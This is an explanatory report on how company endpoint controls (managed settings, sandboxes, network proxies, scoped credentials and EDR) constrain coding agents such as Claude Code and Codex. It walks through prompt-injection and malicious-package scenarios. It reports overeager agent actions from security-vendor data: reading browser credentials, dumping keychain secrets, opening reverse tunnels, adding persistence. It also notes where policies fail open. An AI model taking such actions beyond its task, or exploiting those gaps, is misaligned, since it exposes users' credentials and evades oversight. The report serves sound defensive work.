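# How organizations' endpoint controls affect the safety of coding agents

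## What is a coding agent, and which controls does it meet on a company machine?

A coding agent is software that uses a language model in a loop to edit files, run commands and call tools for programming work. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Some agents run in a provider's cloud, but many run on the developer's laptop. Security teams call laptops and other machines that people work on endpoints. Companies were restricting their endpoints long before agents arrived, mostly to keep out malware and to stop staff from installing whatever they liked, so most of the controls an agent meets on a company laptop weren't designed for agents.

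### The loop, and whose rights it uses

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code uses the request "fix the failing tests" as an example. The program on the laptop sends the request to the model, which responds with an action, in this case running the test suite. The program runs the tests and returns the output to the model. The model then has the program search the source files, read the relevant ones, edit the code and run the tests again. A long task can involve dozens of such actions. The program that carries out the actions and manages the model's input is called the harness.

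*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as a program that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that act on its surroundings. A homemade script of a few dozen lines can meet this definition as fully as a commercial product.

The harness runs under the account of whoever started it. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." On a developer's laptop, that typically includes access to source code, the SSH keys that log the developer in to servers, tokens for cloud services and the internal network. MCP servers, the small programs that give an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, also run with the user's permissions. Unless the agent has its own account, the operating system treats its commands as the developer's.

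A chatbot in a browser tab receives only what the user types, pastes or uploads, and it returns text that the user may or may not act on. The main danger to the employer is what employees paste or upload. Canale and Soulis note that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot. An agent collects files and runs the resulting commands itself, so the user may no longer read the files before the agent uses them or the commands before it runs them.

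### How many developers use agents

JetBrains surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Between May and July, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Claude Code was the most widely used, at 39% of developers, up from 18% in January. GitHub Copilot was at 21% and Codex at 16%. JetBrains sells programming tools, including agents, but it set quotas by region and reweighted the answers, partly to correct for respondents' familiarity with its products.

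Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, reported lower numbers. Its *Agents on a leash* (2026) draws on an April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, in which 59% used agents at work, up from 31% a year earlier. Daily use rose from 14% to 37%. The larger annual survey followed in the autumn. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of AI users work with coding agents, and that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. Only 20% use AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

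These percentages have different bases, which explains some of the gap. The JetBrains figure covers only professional developers and counts both cloud and local agents. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents are volunteers, recruited mainly through the site's own channels. The JetBrains figure is probably the better guide to the profession as a whole, but agents are now common by either measure.

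It is harder to say how many coding agents run under company controls, but employer size is a rough indicator. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), about 36% of the 21,115 people who answered the question about employer size worked for organizations with at least 500 employees, which commonly manage laptops centrally. Another 10.5% worked alone.

### Four kinds of harm

Anthropic attributes agent risk to misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model and attacks that arrive through files, tools or the network, according to a summary by InfoQ (2026) of Anthropic's account of its own products. A slightly finer division is more useful for company laptops, because different controls apply to each kind of harm.

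- An overeager action is a harmful step that an agent takes to finish its task although the user did not ask for it. For example, an agent that is supposed to get the tests passing wipes a shared database because old records make a test fail.
- Prompt injection is text planted in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. For example, a comment in a bug report tells the agent to post the contents of a key file on a public site.
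- A malicious package or extension carries hostile code onto the machine. For example, a library whose name is one letter off a popular one copies the developer's cloud tokens during installation.
- Company data can go to a provider with which the employer has no contract. For example, a developer signs in to an agent with a personal account, and the agent sends proprietary code to the provider as it works.

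The last of these can happen without a malfunction or an attacker. It usually comes with unapproved use, often called shadow AI, in which employees use an AI tool, or a personal account for one, that their employer has not approved. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. That figure covers all kinds of AI, so it is weak evidence about coding agents in particular.

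Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* separates the likelihood of a failure from the damage it could do. The company holds that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Most endpoint controls limit the possible damage. For example, restricting which files a program can open reduces the harm a bad decision can do, without improving the model's judgement.

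### The controls

Employers use mobile device management (MDM) systems, such as Jamf and Microsoft Intune, to centrally control the settings and software on their machines. A machine controlled this way is called a managed device. MDM limits the machine, but it can also deliver an agent's managed settings, which are agent configuration that an administrator sets and the user cannot override.

Application control also limits the machine by allowing only listed programs to start. Administrators usually list them by publisher, location or a digital fingerprint of the file. This can keep an unknown agent from launching. Once an agent is running, though, it mostly starts command shells, the version-control program Git and language runtimes, which a developer's laptop has to allow anyway.

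Removing administrator rights leaves a developer with an ordinary account, which cannot change system-wide software or security settings. An agent running under that account has the same restriction, but it can still reach the developer's own code and keys.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records what programs do on a machine and alerts on or blocks behaviour that resembles an attack. It restricts nothing until a program's behaviour matches a rule. Such rules have trouble identifying agents, because a program that talks to a remote service while launching other programs might be an agent or `npm install`, the everyday command for adding JavaScript packages. Canale and Soulis argue that the two cannot be told apart by behaviour alone.

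An egress allowlist is a list of the network destinations that a machine or program may contact, and all others are refused. An allowlist in a company firewall limits the machine or every machine on the network, while one in an agent's settings limits only that agent.

A sandbox is a boundary, enforced by the operating system, that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a laptop starts in a sandbox that lets it write only to the project folder and its temporary directories and turns off network access. Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default and does not run on native Windows. According to Anthropic's sandboxing guide, it covers shell commands and any processes they start, but not the agent's file tools or MCP servers. To put everything behind one boundary, a company has to run the whole agent inside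 a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program. Endpoint policy can also weaken a sandbox. The stronger of Codex's two Windows sandboxes needs an administrator to approve its setup, and OpenAI offers the weaker one for companies whose policy blocks that setup.

In a permission prompt, the agent asks its user to approve an action before taking it. An automatic reviewer is a model that makes this decision in the user's place, and in bypass mode the agent acts without any prompts. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions with an automatic reviewer, while Codex sends its requests to the user by default. Prompts and sandboxes depend on each other. OpenAI's David Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before the sandbox existed, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access.

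Software approval is a company's process for deciding which tools its staff may use, normally after reviewing the supplier's security and contract terms. It sets rules for employees but doesn't itself block anything on the laptop, so the company must enforce those rules through MDM, application control or network rules, or rely on employees to comply.

Another control, the scoped credential, sits mostly outside the laptop. It is a key or token that permits only the few operations a task needs, whether a human or an agent holds it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) groups scoped credentials with network restrictions, protected folders and reduced privileges as controls that apply to any software in the environment. In the paper's test environment, every program an agent launches inherits the network, file and privilege limits, and the agent encounters each limit only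 as a failed command. The error goes back to the model like any other output, and the loop continues.

### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose a developer with a managed laptop asks an agent to add a date-handling library to a JavaScript project and get the tests to pass. Several controls have already applied by then: the company has approved the agent and signed a contract with its provider, MDM has installed the agent and delivered its settings, and application control has let it start.

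The agent begins by reading files in the project folder. It normally does this without asking the user for permission, and in Claude Code the tool that reads the files runs outside the sandbox. If someone has planted instructions in one of those files, almost nothing on the laptop prevents them from reaching the model, and the controls can only act on what the agent does afterwards.

Next the model asks to run `npm install` with the name of the library. A permission prompt can appear at this point, or an automatic reviewer can step in. By default, Codex needs approval here because the command uses the network. The developer sees a familiar command and will probably approve it. The blog Arrange Act Assert points out a problem with this, which is that people judge the command in front of them while the agent goes on to the next step.

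When the command starts, application control allows npm because it is on the approved list, and EDR records the new processes. npm then contacts the public package registry. An egress allowlist could block the connection, but developers who install packages directly from that registry need it on the list, and the allowlist then won't stop a malicious package hosted there.

Some packages include a script that runs automatically once the download finishes, so a malicious package can do its damage without a second prompt. The script runs with the developer's rights. If those exclude administrator rights, it cannot readily alter the system, but it can still read the keys in the developer's home folder. A sandbox around the installation helps because the script runs inside it too, as the third-party guide claudefa.st notes. However, Claude Code's sandbox needs extra configuration to keep commands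 from reading such files. Without it, the remaining protection is the network limit, which can stop the script from sending a stolen key to an address outside the allowed list. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* treats file and network limits as a pair because a compromised agent with open network access could send the keys out, and one with open file access could break out of the sandbox and regain network access. EDR might also raise an alert if the script's behaviour matches a known pattern of theft.

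Next, the agent runs the tests. Anthropic gives `npm test` as an example of a trusted command that a user can allow in advance to avoid repeated prompts. Allowing it also allows whatever the test script contains, including code the agent has just written. If that code clears a shared database, the developer may see no prompt, and EDR will probably raise no alert, because an ordinary database connection does not look like an attack. A credential scoped to read-only access would make the database reject the deletion.

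Throughout the task, the harness also sends file contents and command output to the model's provider. An agent that relies on a remote model cannot work without this traffic, so prompts and sandboxes mostly do not restrict it. The contract behind the approved account protects the company here. An egress allowlist can block other providers, but it often cannot distinguish the approved account from a developer's personal account with the same provider, because both use the same network address.

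## What can an organization enforce on a managed machine?

An organization can control an approved agent through managed settings. The agent's own program applies these settings, so they hold only for that agent. The organization can also use the operating system, the network and credential permissions to limit what programs on the machine can reach. The operating system, a proxy or a remote server applies these limits, so they hold whether or not the agent's program checks a particular action.

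### How Claude Code receives its settings

Claude Code reads its settings from JSON files. Developers have their own files, and a project can have another. Managed settings override all of these, as well as any options a developer types when starting the program. In a few security-related cases, a developer's value still applies, but only if it is stricter than the managed one.

The quickest way to deploy a policy is to write a file called `managed-settings.json` and use the company's existing tools to place it in a system folder on each machine (`/etc/claude-code/` on Linux). Before the full rollout, an administrator installs the file on one machine and runs `/status` in Claude Code there to confirm that the policy is in force.

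The file is one of four possible sources, which Claude Code checks in this order:

| Rank | Source | Where the policy sits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote settings, from Anthropic's admin console or a gateway the company runs | A server, usually with a copy on the laptop | The organization's Owners in the console, or whoever runs the gateway |
| 2 | MDM or operating-system policy | macOS managed preferences or the machine-wide Windows registry | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
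| 3 | Managed settings file | A system folder | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| 4 | User section of the Windows registry | The user's own registry entries | The user |

By default, Claude Code uses the first source that delivers any policy setting and ignores the rest. If a company puts a strict policy file on every laptop and someone later sets a default model in the admin console, the console policy replaces the file. The only exceptions are a few settings that Claude Code reads from every administrator's source. Developers get no warning, although `/status` lists the skipped source. Since version 2.1.242, administrators can have Claude Code merge the first three sources instead. Merging also applies the permissions that lower-ranked sources grant, so Anthropic advises it only where administrators control all of those sources.

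Remote settings are the easiest to deploy because they need no device management. According to Anthropic, Claude Code fetches them at startup and every hour, and keeps a copy to use when it can't reach the server. If a machine has never fetched them and the first attempt fails, Claude Code normally starts without them. Even when the fetch works, a first session can run briefly before the restrictions take effect. The `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` setting prevents this by making Claude Code exit unless it gets a fresh policy, but developers then can't start the agent when a network fault separates the company from Anthropic.

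Where a session runs also affects which policy it gets. Settings stored on the laptop cover the terminal, the editor extensions and the Code tab of the desktop app. Sessions in Anthropic's cloud cannot read these settings and need remote ones. Many developers on Windows work inside WSL, a Linux environment that runs alongside it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code in WSL reads only the Linux settings file by default, so an administrator has to extend the Windows policy to WSL.

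The effect of a mistake in a policy depends on the kind of mistake and the version of Claude Code. If the settings file is not valid JSON, Claude Code does not start. If a setting has only one restrictive value, as the ban on bypass mode does, recent versions apply that value when they can't read the one entered. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value among the sandbox settings could make Claude Code discard nearly all of them, so a typo might have left a company without the sandbox it thought it had configured. An administrator can require a minimum version, but Claude Code ignores the requirement if the value entered for it is invalid.

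### A short policy, line by line

The first example in Anthropic's guide to managed settings blocks two file reads, turns off bypass mode and accepts only managed permission rules. A policy of that kind could look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)", "Read(~/.ssh/**)"],
    "disableBypassPermissionsMode": "disable"
  },
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": true
}
```

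The `deny` line lists a project's `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys, and the folder that holds the developer's SSH keys. It stops Claude Code's file-reading tool from opening them, whatever the developer has allowed elsewhere. It does not cover secrets stored under other names. On its own, it also does not make the operating system block programs the agent launches, so a test suite can still load `.env` to connect to a database. To block such programs, the administrator has to turn on the sandbox, which applies the same denied paths to the commands inside it.

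The next line removes bypass mode. Commands that the policy allows in advance still run without a prompt, and developers can still approve a harmful command when asked. A company that wants a person to answer the prompts must also set `disableAutoMode`, which turns off Claude Code's automatic reviewer.

Claude Code normally combines lists from different levels, so developers can add entries to the list of allowed actions, though they cannot remove an entry from the managed `deny` list. The last line sets `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from the developer's files, the project's files and the command line. That includes protective rules, so if a team has written its own ban on touching a production folder, the administrator has to copy it into the managed policy. Developers also lose the rules they wrote to avoid repeated prompts, and will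 probably see more prompts. The setting covers only permission rules, and separate settings lock MCP servers and network destinations.

Together the three lines make it harder for a developer to loosen the agent's permissions. They do little about a malicious package.

### Requirements and defaults in Codex

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* divides an administrator's settings for Codex into requirements, which users cannot override, and managed defaults, which they can. Requirements go in `requirements.toml`. For example, a requirement can limit the sandbox modes to `read-only` and `workspace-write`, which rules out the mode that gives the agent full access. Another can rule out the approval policy `never`, under which Codex never asks for approval. If a developer's own setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a compatible value and notifies the developer.

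Managed defaults, set in `managed_config.toml`, are the values Codex starts with. Developers can change them during a session, and Codex restores them at the next launch. They therefore suit preferences, such as where to send logs, but can't enforce a sandbox mode.

Codex requirements can come from OpenAI's cloud service, MDM on macOS or a system file, in descending order of priority. Unlike Claude Code by default, Codex merges these sources setting by setting, so a lower source fills in whatever a higher one leaves open. If the colleague in the earlier example had used Codex, the strict file would have still applied wherever the console policy left a setting open. Codex does not merge cloud policies from different groups, so a user who belongs to two groups with separate policies gets only the first one that matches.

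As OpenAI described it in June 2026, Codex applies cloud requirements on a best-effort basis. It uses a valid signed copy on the laptop if there is one and otherwise tries to fetch the requirements. If the fetch fails, Codex continues without them, but requirements from MDM or a system file still apply.

Administrators can also block Codex from reading particular files. Codex needs its sandbox running to enforce this, so it rules out full access. On native Windows, the block covers only Codex's direct file tools, so commands that the agent launches can still read the files. The same policy can therefore give a company's Windows laptops weaker protection than its Macs.

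A newer system, labelled as beta in OpenAI's *Permissions* in July, combines file and network rules into named permission profiles. An administrator can list the profiles developers may choose, and Codex denies all others, including any OpenAI adds in later versions. Profiles do not combine with the older sandbox settings, and OpenAI advises companies to keep the older restriction in place until every machine runs Codex 0.138.0 or later.

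Codex has kept changing since then. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), which reproduces one developer's public changes to the Codex code, includes a 7 August addition that lets administrators require automatic review for particular models. When a session uses one of those models, Codex sends approval requests to the automatic reviewer and reduces full access to `workspace-write`. By 18 November Codex had reached version 0.169.1, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026). An administrator who relies on documentation from the summer should test the policy on the version their developers have.

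### Policies for the editor

Many developers run agents inside Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor. Microsoft's *Centrally manage VS Code settings with policies* lists policies that administrators can deliver through MDM or a system file to override users' own settings. Administrators can turn agent mode off, stop the editor from approving every tool automatically, and restrict extensions and MCP servers to approved lists. Another policy disables all AI features until the user signs in to a GitHub account that belongs to an approved organization.

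These policies also have gaps. If a value contains a syntax error, VS Code does not apply the setting, whereas Claude Code does not start if it cannot parse its managed file. The network filter for agents covers the built-in browser and the tool that fetches web pages, but not every command the agent runs. One policy can keep VS Code from installing GitHub's command-line agent, but does not affect a copy the developer installed separately.

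By November 2026 Microsoft had also deprecated VS Code's older sandbox policies. In the newer component that runs Copilot agents, the old policy for turning on the sandbox only sets a default, which users can override. To require the sandbox, administrators have to use a different managed setting, `sandbox.enabled`. A company that hasn't updated its policy since the change may be letting users turn off a sandbox it meant to require.

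### Why a sandbox also binds child processes

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox attaches limits to a process, and the kernel checks each of the process's requests against them. Any program the process starts inherits the limits, as do any programs started further down the chain. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives Git, package managers and test runners as examples of tools that stay within these limits when Codex launches them.

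OpenAI's Codex sandboxes commands differently on each operating system. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, a framework built into the system. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap, which gives a process a restricted view of the machine, and seccomp, which limits the kinds of request the process can make to the kernel. The stronger version of the Windows sandbox runs commands under separate accounts with few privileges and adds firewall rules.

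A rule that matches command text applies earlier, before the command starts. The agent's program compares the text with a pattern, then allows the command, blocks it or asks the user. In Anthropic's example, a rule against `curl`, a common download tool, matches the command as Claude usually writes it but can miss other forms that run the same program. More importantly, the rule does not control what a command does once it starts, so a rule that allows `npm test` does not limit the test code. Anthropic therefore recommends adding the sandbox's network limits, which do not depend on how a command is worded.

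Text rules are still useful because they can separate operations that a sandbox can't distinguish. For example, `kubectl`, a tool for managing servers, contacts the same address whether it lists resources or deletes them. A network limit has to allow both or neither, while a text rule can allow listing and require approval for deleting.

A sandbox also covers only part of what an agent can do. Codex's permission profiles govern the commands it runs locally, but MCP servers, connectors to other services and browser tools have separate controls. A user or reviewer can also approve a command to run outside the sandbox. Even an edit made inside the sandbox can have effects outside it, because a developer may later run a build script the agent changed, with full rights. For this reason, Codex makes some sensitive folders read-only even inside a project the agent may edit. These include `.git`,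 which holds the version history and can contain scripts that Git runs automatically.

An agent can run entirely inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files, but the container protects only what is outside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can steal anything inside, including Codex's login credentials.

### How a network proxy applies an allowlist

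A sandbox can block all network access, but developers need to download packages and reach company services. To allow only some traffic, the sandbox sends outgoing requests through a proxy, a small program on the same machine that forwards a request only if its destination is on an egress allowlist.

Codex has separate settings for network access and the proxy, and the proxy's list of allowed and denied addresses takes effect only when both are on. If network access is off, turning on the user's proxy setting changes nothing. If network access is on and the proxy is off, commands can reach any address. When both are on, an empty list blocks all external destinations, and a denied address stays blocked even if a broader entry allows it. Administrators can configure the proxy through requirements without depending on the user's setting, but those requirements do not turn on network access by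 themselves.

The proxy also blocks addresses on the local machine and the company's private network unless someone allows them. Without this rule, the agent could reach company systems through a public-looking name that leads to an internal address. Codex looks up each name before connecting, but OpenAI acknowledges that this check reduces the risk without removing it. OpenAI advises companies that expect such attacks to enforce network limits at a lower layer too.

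Administrators can prevent developers from adding to the list of allowed domains by setting `allowManagedDomainsOnly` in Claude Code or `managed_allowed_domains_only` in Codex. Even then, the list controls only where data can go. If it includes a site where anyone can create an account and upload files, the proxy will allow uploads of company code to that site as well as legitimate downloads from it.

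### What scoped credentials add

The server that receives a request can check whether the credential permits the operation, which a network allowlist cannot do. For example, a database refuses a deletion sent with a read-only credential, no matter which program sends it, how the agent phrased the command or whether the laptop has a sandbox. The limit also holds if someone steals the credential and uses it on another machine, though the thief can still read the data.

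OpenAI's *示例配置*, a Chinese-language sample configuration, shows two ways to restrict an agent's use of services it reaches through MCP servers. One is to request a login limited to certain scopes, such as `read:docs` for reading documents. The other is to list the tools that Codex may use, for example by enabling one that lists issues in a GitHub project and disabling one that deletes them. The service enforces the scope for any program that holds the token, but the tool list is enforced by Codex and doesn't restrict other programs with the same token.

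Companies can also keep credentials away from the agent's commands. Developers often store cloud keys in environment variables, named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. By default, Codex passes all of them to the commands it runs. An administrator or developer can make it remove variables whose names contain `KEY`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN`, and add filters for particular services such as Amazon's cloud. These filters check only names, so they miss a secret stored under an ordinary name. Codex's cloud version makes the secrets a company configures there available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent begins work.

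Scoped credentials take more effort to set up than a line in a settings file, because someone has to decide what each task needs and create a matching credential in each service. They also need file limits that stop the agent from reading broader credentials on the same laptop. A read-only database token gives little protection if the agent can read the developer's full-access token in another folder.

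### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a deployment that combines most of these controls. OpenAI requires its staff to run Codex in `read-only` or `workspace-write` mode, so full access is not available. The example configuration also lets the agent write to `~/development`. Requests to go beyond the sandbox go to an automatic reviewer.

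The published configuration turns on the network proxy and allows Microsoft's login service and OpenAI's domains. It blocks `pastebin.com`, a site for posting text publicly, and requires approval for unfamiliar destinations. Web search uses only OpenAI's stored index of results, which reduces the agent's exposure to instructions an attacker has recently planted on a live page.

OpenAI also requires staff to log in to Codex through ChatGPT, using the company's workspace. This keeps personal accounts out of Codex, which an egress allowlist often cannot do. Claude Code has a similar setting, `forceLoginOrgUUID`. Anthropic offers Tenant Restrictions, which let a company limit, at the network level, which organizations' accounts its users can access. Codex stores login credentials in a file by default, but OpenAI has it use the operating system's protected store instead.

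Command rules can let an agent do routine work outside the sandbox without approval. OpenAI's examples allow it to view and list proposed code changes on GitHub and inspect servers with `kubectl`. Other rules can block dangerous commands or send them for review. The credentials used by the approved inspection commands still determine what those commands can reveal.

The sandbox and network restrictions appear in `requirements.toml`, but the examples for login, credential storage and automatic review appear in `config.toml`, the ordinary settings file. A company that copied the examples without a managed layer would therefore enforce only some of them. OpenAI combines cloud requirements, macOS preferences and local requirements files, partly to test different configurations on different teams. It also collects the agent's logs for its security staff.

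OpenAI is describing its own product, Codex, here. It says it tracks how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts, but gives no figures for this or for incidents before and after the controls took effect. Its account is a useful example of a configuration, but provides little evidence of how much harm the configuration prevents.

### How far a policy reaches

Managed settings apply to only one product. Anthropic states that Claude Code's policy does not cover developers who call Anthropic's models from another tool, and Codex requirements and VS Code policies have the same limit. A company with three approved agents has to maintain three policies, which use different names for similar controls and behave differently when something goes wrong. An unapproved agent reads none of these policies, but application control, company-wide network limits and scoped credentials can still restrict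 it because they do not depend on the agent to apply them.

How hard a policy is to tamper with also depends on its source. Anthropic calls remote settings a "client-side control, not a security boundary", and says that users of unmanaged devices can bypass them without administrator rights. It considers settings on MDM-managed devices stronger because the operating system can protect them from changes by the user. When both are present, Claude Code by default puts the remote policy first, even though the MDM policy is harder to tamper with. A company that uses both can merge them or repeat its important restrictions in each.

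Operating-system protection depends on who has administrator rights. Developers often want these rights to install compilers, drivers and other tools, and any developer or agent that has them can also edit the policy. MDM can restore the approved version on a schedule, but that does not undo anything the agent did in the meantime.

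## What does endpoint detection see when an agent works?

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) records an agent's work as operating-system events. Its sensor on the laptop records when a program starts, which program started it, the command line, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts. EDR normally has no record of what the developer asked for, so an agent that reads a saved password to test a login page can leave almost the same traces as a thief who reads that password.

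### How a behavioural rule works

Traditional antivirus software compares files with known malware, so it misses an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses programs already on the machine. The security company CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, according to the Chinese-language news report *AI 編碼工具觸發端點資安規則 恐模糊正常與惡意行為界線* (葉, 2026). EDR products therefore also have rules about behaviour.

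A behavioural rule describes an event, or a combination of events, that often accompanies an attack. One simple published rule, Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files*, raises a high-severity alert when a program on a list of AI tools opens, creates or changes a sensitive file. Other rules check ancestry, the chain of programs that led to the event.

When a rule matches, the product may block the action, alert an analyst, or store the match as context for later alerts. Vendors often group their rules by the attacker's likely goal, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. Its categories include credential access (obtaining passwords and keys), persistence (keeping access after a restart), and command and control (communicating with a machine the attacker has taken over).

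Coding agents do many of the same things in ordinary work. They open shells, download installers, read keys to log in to services and leave programs running in the background. Canale and Soulis point out that vendors tune behavioural engines on malicious activity, whereas an agent does what its user asked. They conclude that the useful question is whether the company has authorized the tool. Checking authorization helps with unapproved agents, but an authorized agent can still take an overeager action or follow a planted instruction.

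### A week of Sophos data

In July 2026 the security company Sophos published *When AI agents look like attackers*, which describes the Sophos rules that coding agents were triggering. It covers seven days of June data from the company's behavioural engine on Windows. It counts machines rather than alerts, so one machine that sets off many alerts doesn't dominate the results.

Among the rules that block an action, credential access made up 56.2% and execution, meaning attempts to run suspicious code, made up 28.8%. Among the silent rules, evasion of defences made up 38.5% and command and control made up 34.0%. Sophos attributes the silent matches to agents' network calls, the programs they launch and command lines that resemble those of attackers.

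One rule accounted for 42.6% of the credential-access share. It matches when a program uses Windows' data-protection service to decrypt credentials stored by a browser. In one example, Claude Code was automating a browser with GStack, a popular pack of extra skills for agents, and GStack's browsing skill decrypted the data. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but thinks the rule should have fired. In another, Claude Code, running in bypass mode, closed the browser, ran a script that read the browser's credential stores, and listed the logins saved in Windows.

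Sophos also describes an agent in Cursor that tried to put a script in the Windows startup folder, whose contents run whenever the user logs in. A rule blocked the attempt. The file name suggested that the script was related to a particular application, but Sophos did not have the script's contents and could not confirm its purpose.

These percentages show which kinds of rules agents trigger, but not how often an agent triggers one. Sophos gives no absolute counts, no share of agent machines affected and no rate of true attacks. The sample may also be small, since the three largest blocking shares (56.2%, 28.8% and 4.1%) match 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 after rounding, though larger totals would also fit. Sophos calls the analysis a "first-pass, short signal dump".

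### How many alerts are false

Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage, has published a larger data set. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts from Intezer's customers and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI. Intezer classified 94.1% of these as noise, meaning legitimate activity that matched a detection; 5.8% as real risks without a compromise; and 0.02% as real attacks.

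That last share comes to about 15 alerts. According to Fishbein, none was a compromise caused by an organization's own agent. The confirmed attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

Between 77% and 99% of alerts from the noisiest detections were benign. For example, the genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop app triggered ransomware alerts at several customers. One detection at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict. It had matched a Windows file-unpacking tool that a developer's agent was using to set up a shell.

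The 5.8% matter despite being few. Many of these alerts concerned agents in bypass mode, and some recorded overeager actions. One agent that needed a single token wrote every secret in the Mac's keychain, the system's password store, to a temporary file. Another opened a tunnel from a developer's machine to the public internet. Neither case involved an attacker, but both exposed the company, and an analyst used to dismissing alerts about agents could easily have missed them.

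The 94.1% figure is useful, but it is not a false-alarm rate for coding agents because the data also include phishing, sign-ins to AI services and uploads to chatbots. Intezer classified the alerts itself and has an interest in showing that people cannot handle them unaided. The data include only alerts, so they cannot show how many ordinary agent sessions raise none or how many attacks went undetected.

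Fishbein reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and elsewhere in the same article describes an 18-fold rise in six months. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of these alerts automatically and sent only 5.4% to an analyst, but a company without such a system would have to handle the alerts some other way.

### Tunnels on a developer's Mac

Some alerts remain ambiguous even after investigation. Elastic, which sells EDR software, described one from July 2026 on a developer's Mac that had Claude Code installed.

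The laptop had been triggering alerts since 20 July, mostly about tunnelling and VPN programs and programs that AI tools had launched. On 23 July, Claude Code was running with flags that allow bypass mode. It started shells that logged in to a web application at a temporary public address, with the password visible in the command, and retrieved figures on spending and advertising. The session also opened a reverse tunnel, which lets people on the internet reach a program on the laptop without changing the firewall's inbound rules. Finally, it installed LaunchAgents, macOS files that start programs automatically, to keep the application and its tunnels running after a logout or restart.

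Elastic's investigators traced the logins, the tunnel and the LaunchAgents to the Claude Code session through the chain of parent programs. They had weaker evidence linking some other events to it. A second tunnelling program first appeared under an ordinary shell and later under the system's launcher. Two days earlier, the common command `cat` had changed one of Claude Code's memory files, but that may just have been the agent updating its notes.

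The chain of programs does not show who wanted the tunnel. The developer may have asked the agent to publish a dashboard and check that it worked, or someone else may have used the agent to get into an exposed service. Elastic does not rule out either explanation. The tunnelling services have both legitimate and criminal uses, so their poor reputation with malware scanners does not show which is right.

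Different rules matched the unusual web addresses, the tunnelling service and the LaunchAgents. No rule covered the whole sequence, so the investigators had to reconstruct the session from the separate alerts.

Elastic also reviewed a clearer case on another machine, where a Cursor agent tried to dump the decrypted keychain and extract login tokens for other services. Endpoint controls blocked the dump. But keychain access can also be innocent. Claude Code's documented behaviour includes a command that reads its own login token from the keychain and prints it.

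### Whether to exempt agents

A security team can remove most of this noise by telling the EDR product to ignore whatever an approved agent starts. The exemption also applies to anyone who acts through the agent. If a prompt injection makes Claude Code upload a key, the upload runs under Claude Code, and so does the install script of a malicious package that Claude Code downloads.

Attackers can also use a trusted agent's name. On 29 October 2026 a tampered version of the Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's extension marketplace. Cursor's *Security notice* says that Anthropic did not develop it and that it affected at most 5,000 users. Bot Mutiny's *Cursor* (2026), which summarizes the notice, reports that the extension tried to install an attacker's login key, open a reverse tunnel and keep the tunnel running with a LaunchAgent or a Windows scheduled task. The Japanese version of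 Cursor's notice says that an error in the malicious code made this fail in all but rare cases. These actions closely resemble those on Elastic's Mac. Because extensions run as part of the editor, a company that had exempted everything Cursor starts would probably have received no alert.

Intruders can also run coding agents. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who ran about a dozen agents through a commercial coding assistant inside a customer's network to develop malware, and who later deployed ransomware. An exemption based only on the coding assistant's name could have helped hide that work.

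If an organization exempts nothing, its endpoint detection can block legitimate agents and raise false alarms. In *False Positive*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the EDR product SentinelOne treated Google's coding agent Antigravity as ransomware and quarantined it whenever it started. A developer whose approved tool is quarantined can't use it until someone changes the rule. Canale and Soulis note that each false alarm also takes analysts a few minutes, and argue that a detector that interrupts every build with a notice would lose users' trust within a day.

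Analysts who ignore low-severity alerts to save time can miss real attacks. Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you* reports that nearly 2% of confirmed endpoint incidents came from alerts initially labelled low-severity or informational. This figure also comes from a company that sells a way to investigate every alert.

Sophos favours deciding rule by rule whether to loosen detection for agents. It has already loosened one rule, written more than five years ago to catch a way of disguising PowerShell commands, because agents now produce similar formatting in ordinary work. It thinks other rules should keep firing whether a person or an agent caused the activity, such as those for decrypting browser credentials, writing to startup folders and trying one download tool after another when the first is blocked. This distinction is sensible, because a script that decrypts a developer's browser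 passwords puts them at risk even when the task is legitimate, while oddly formatted PowerShell does no harm by itself.

Security teams can also narrow an exemption. 葉 suggests considering the program that launched the command, the project folder and the reputation of the download source. A team could then let an agent fetch an installer from a well-known site without letting it read the keychain.

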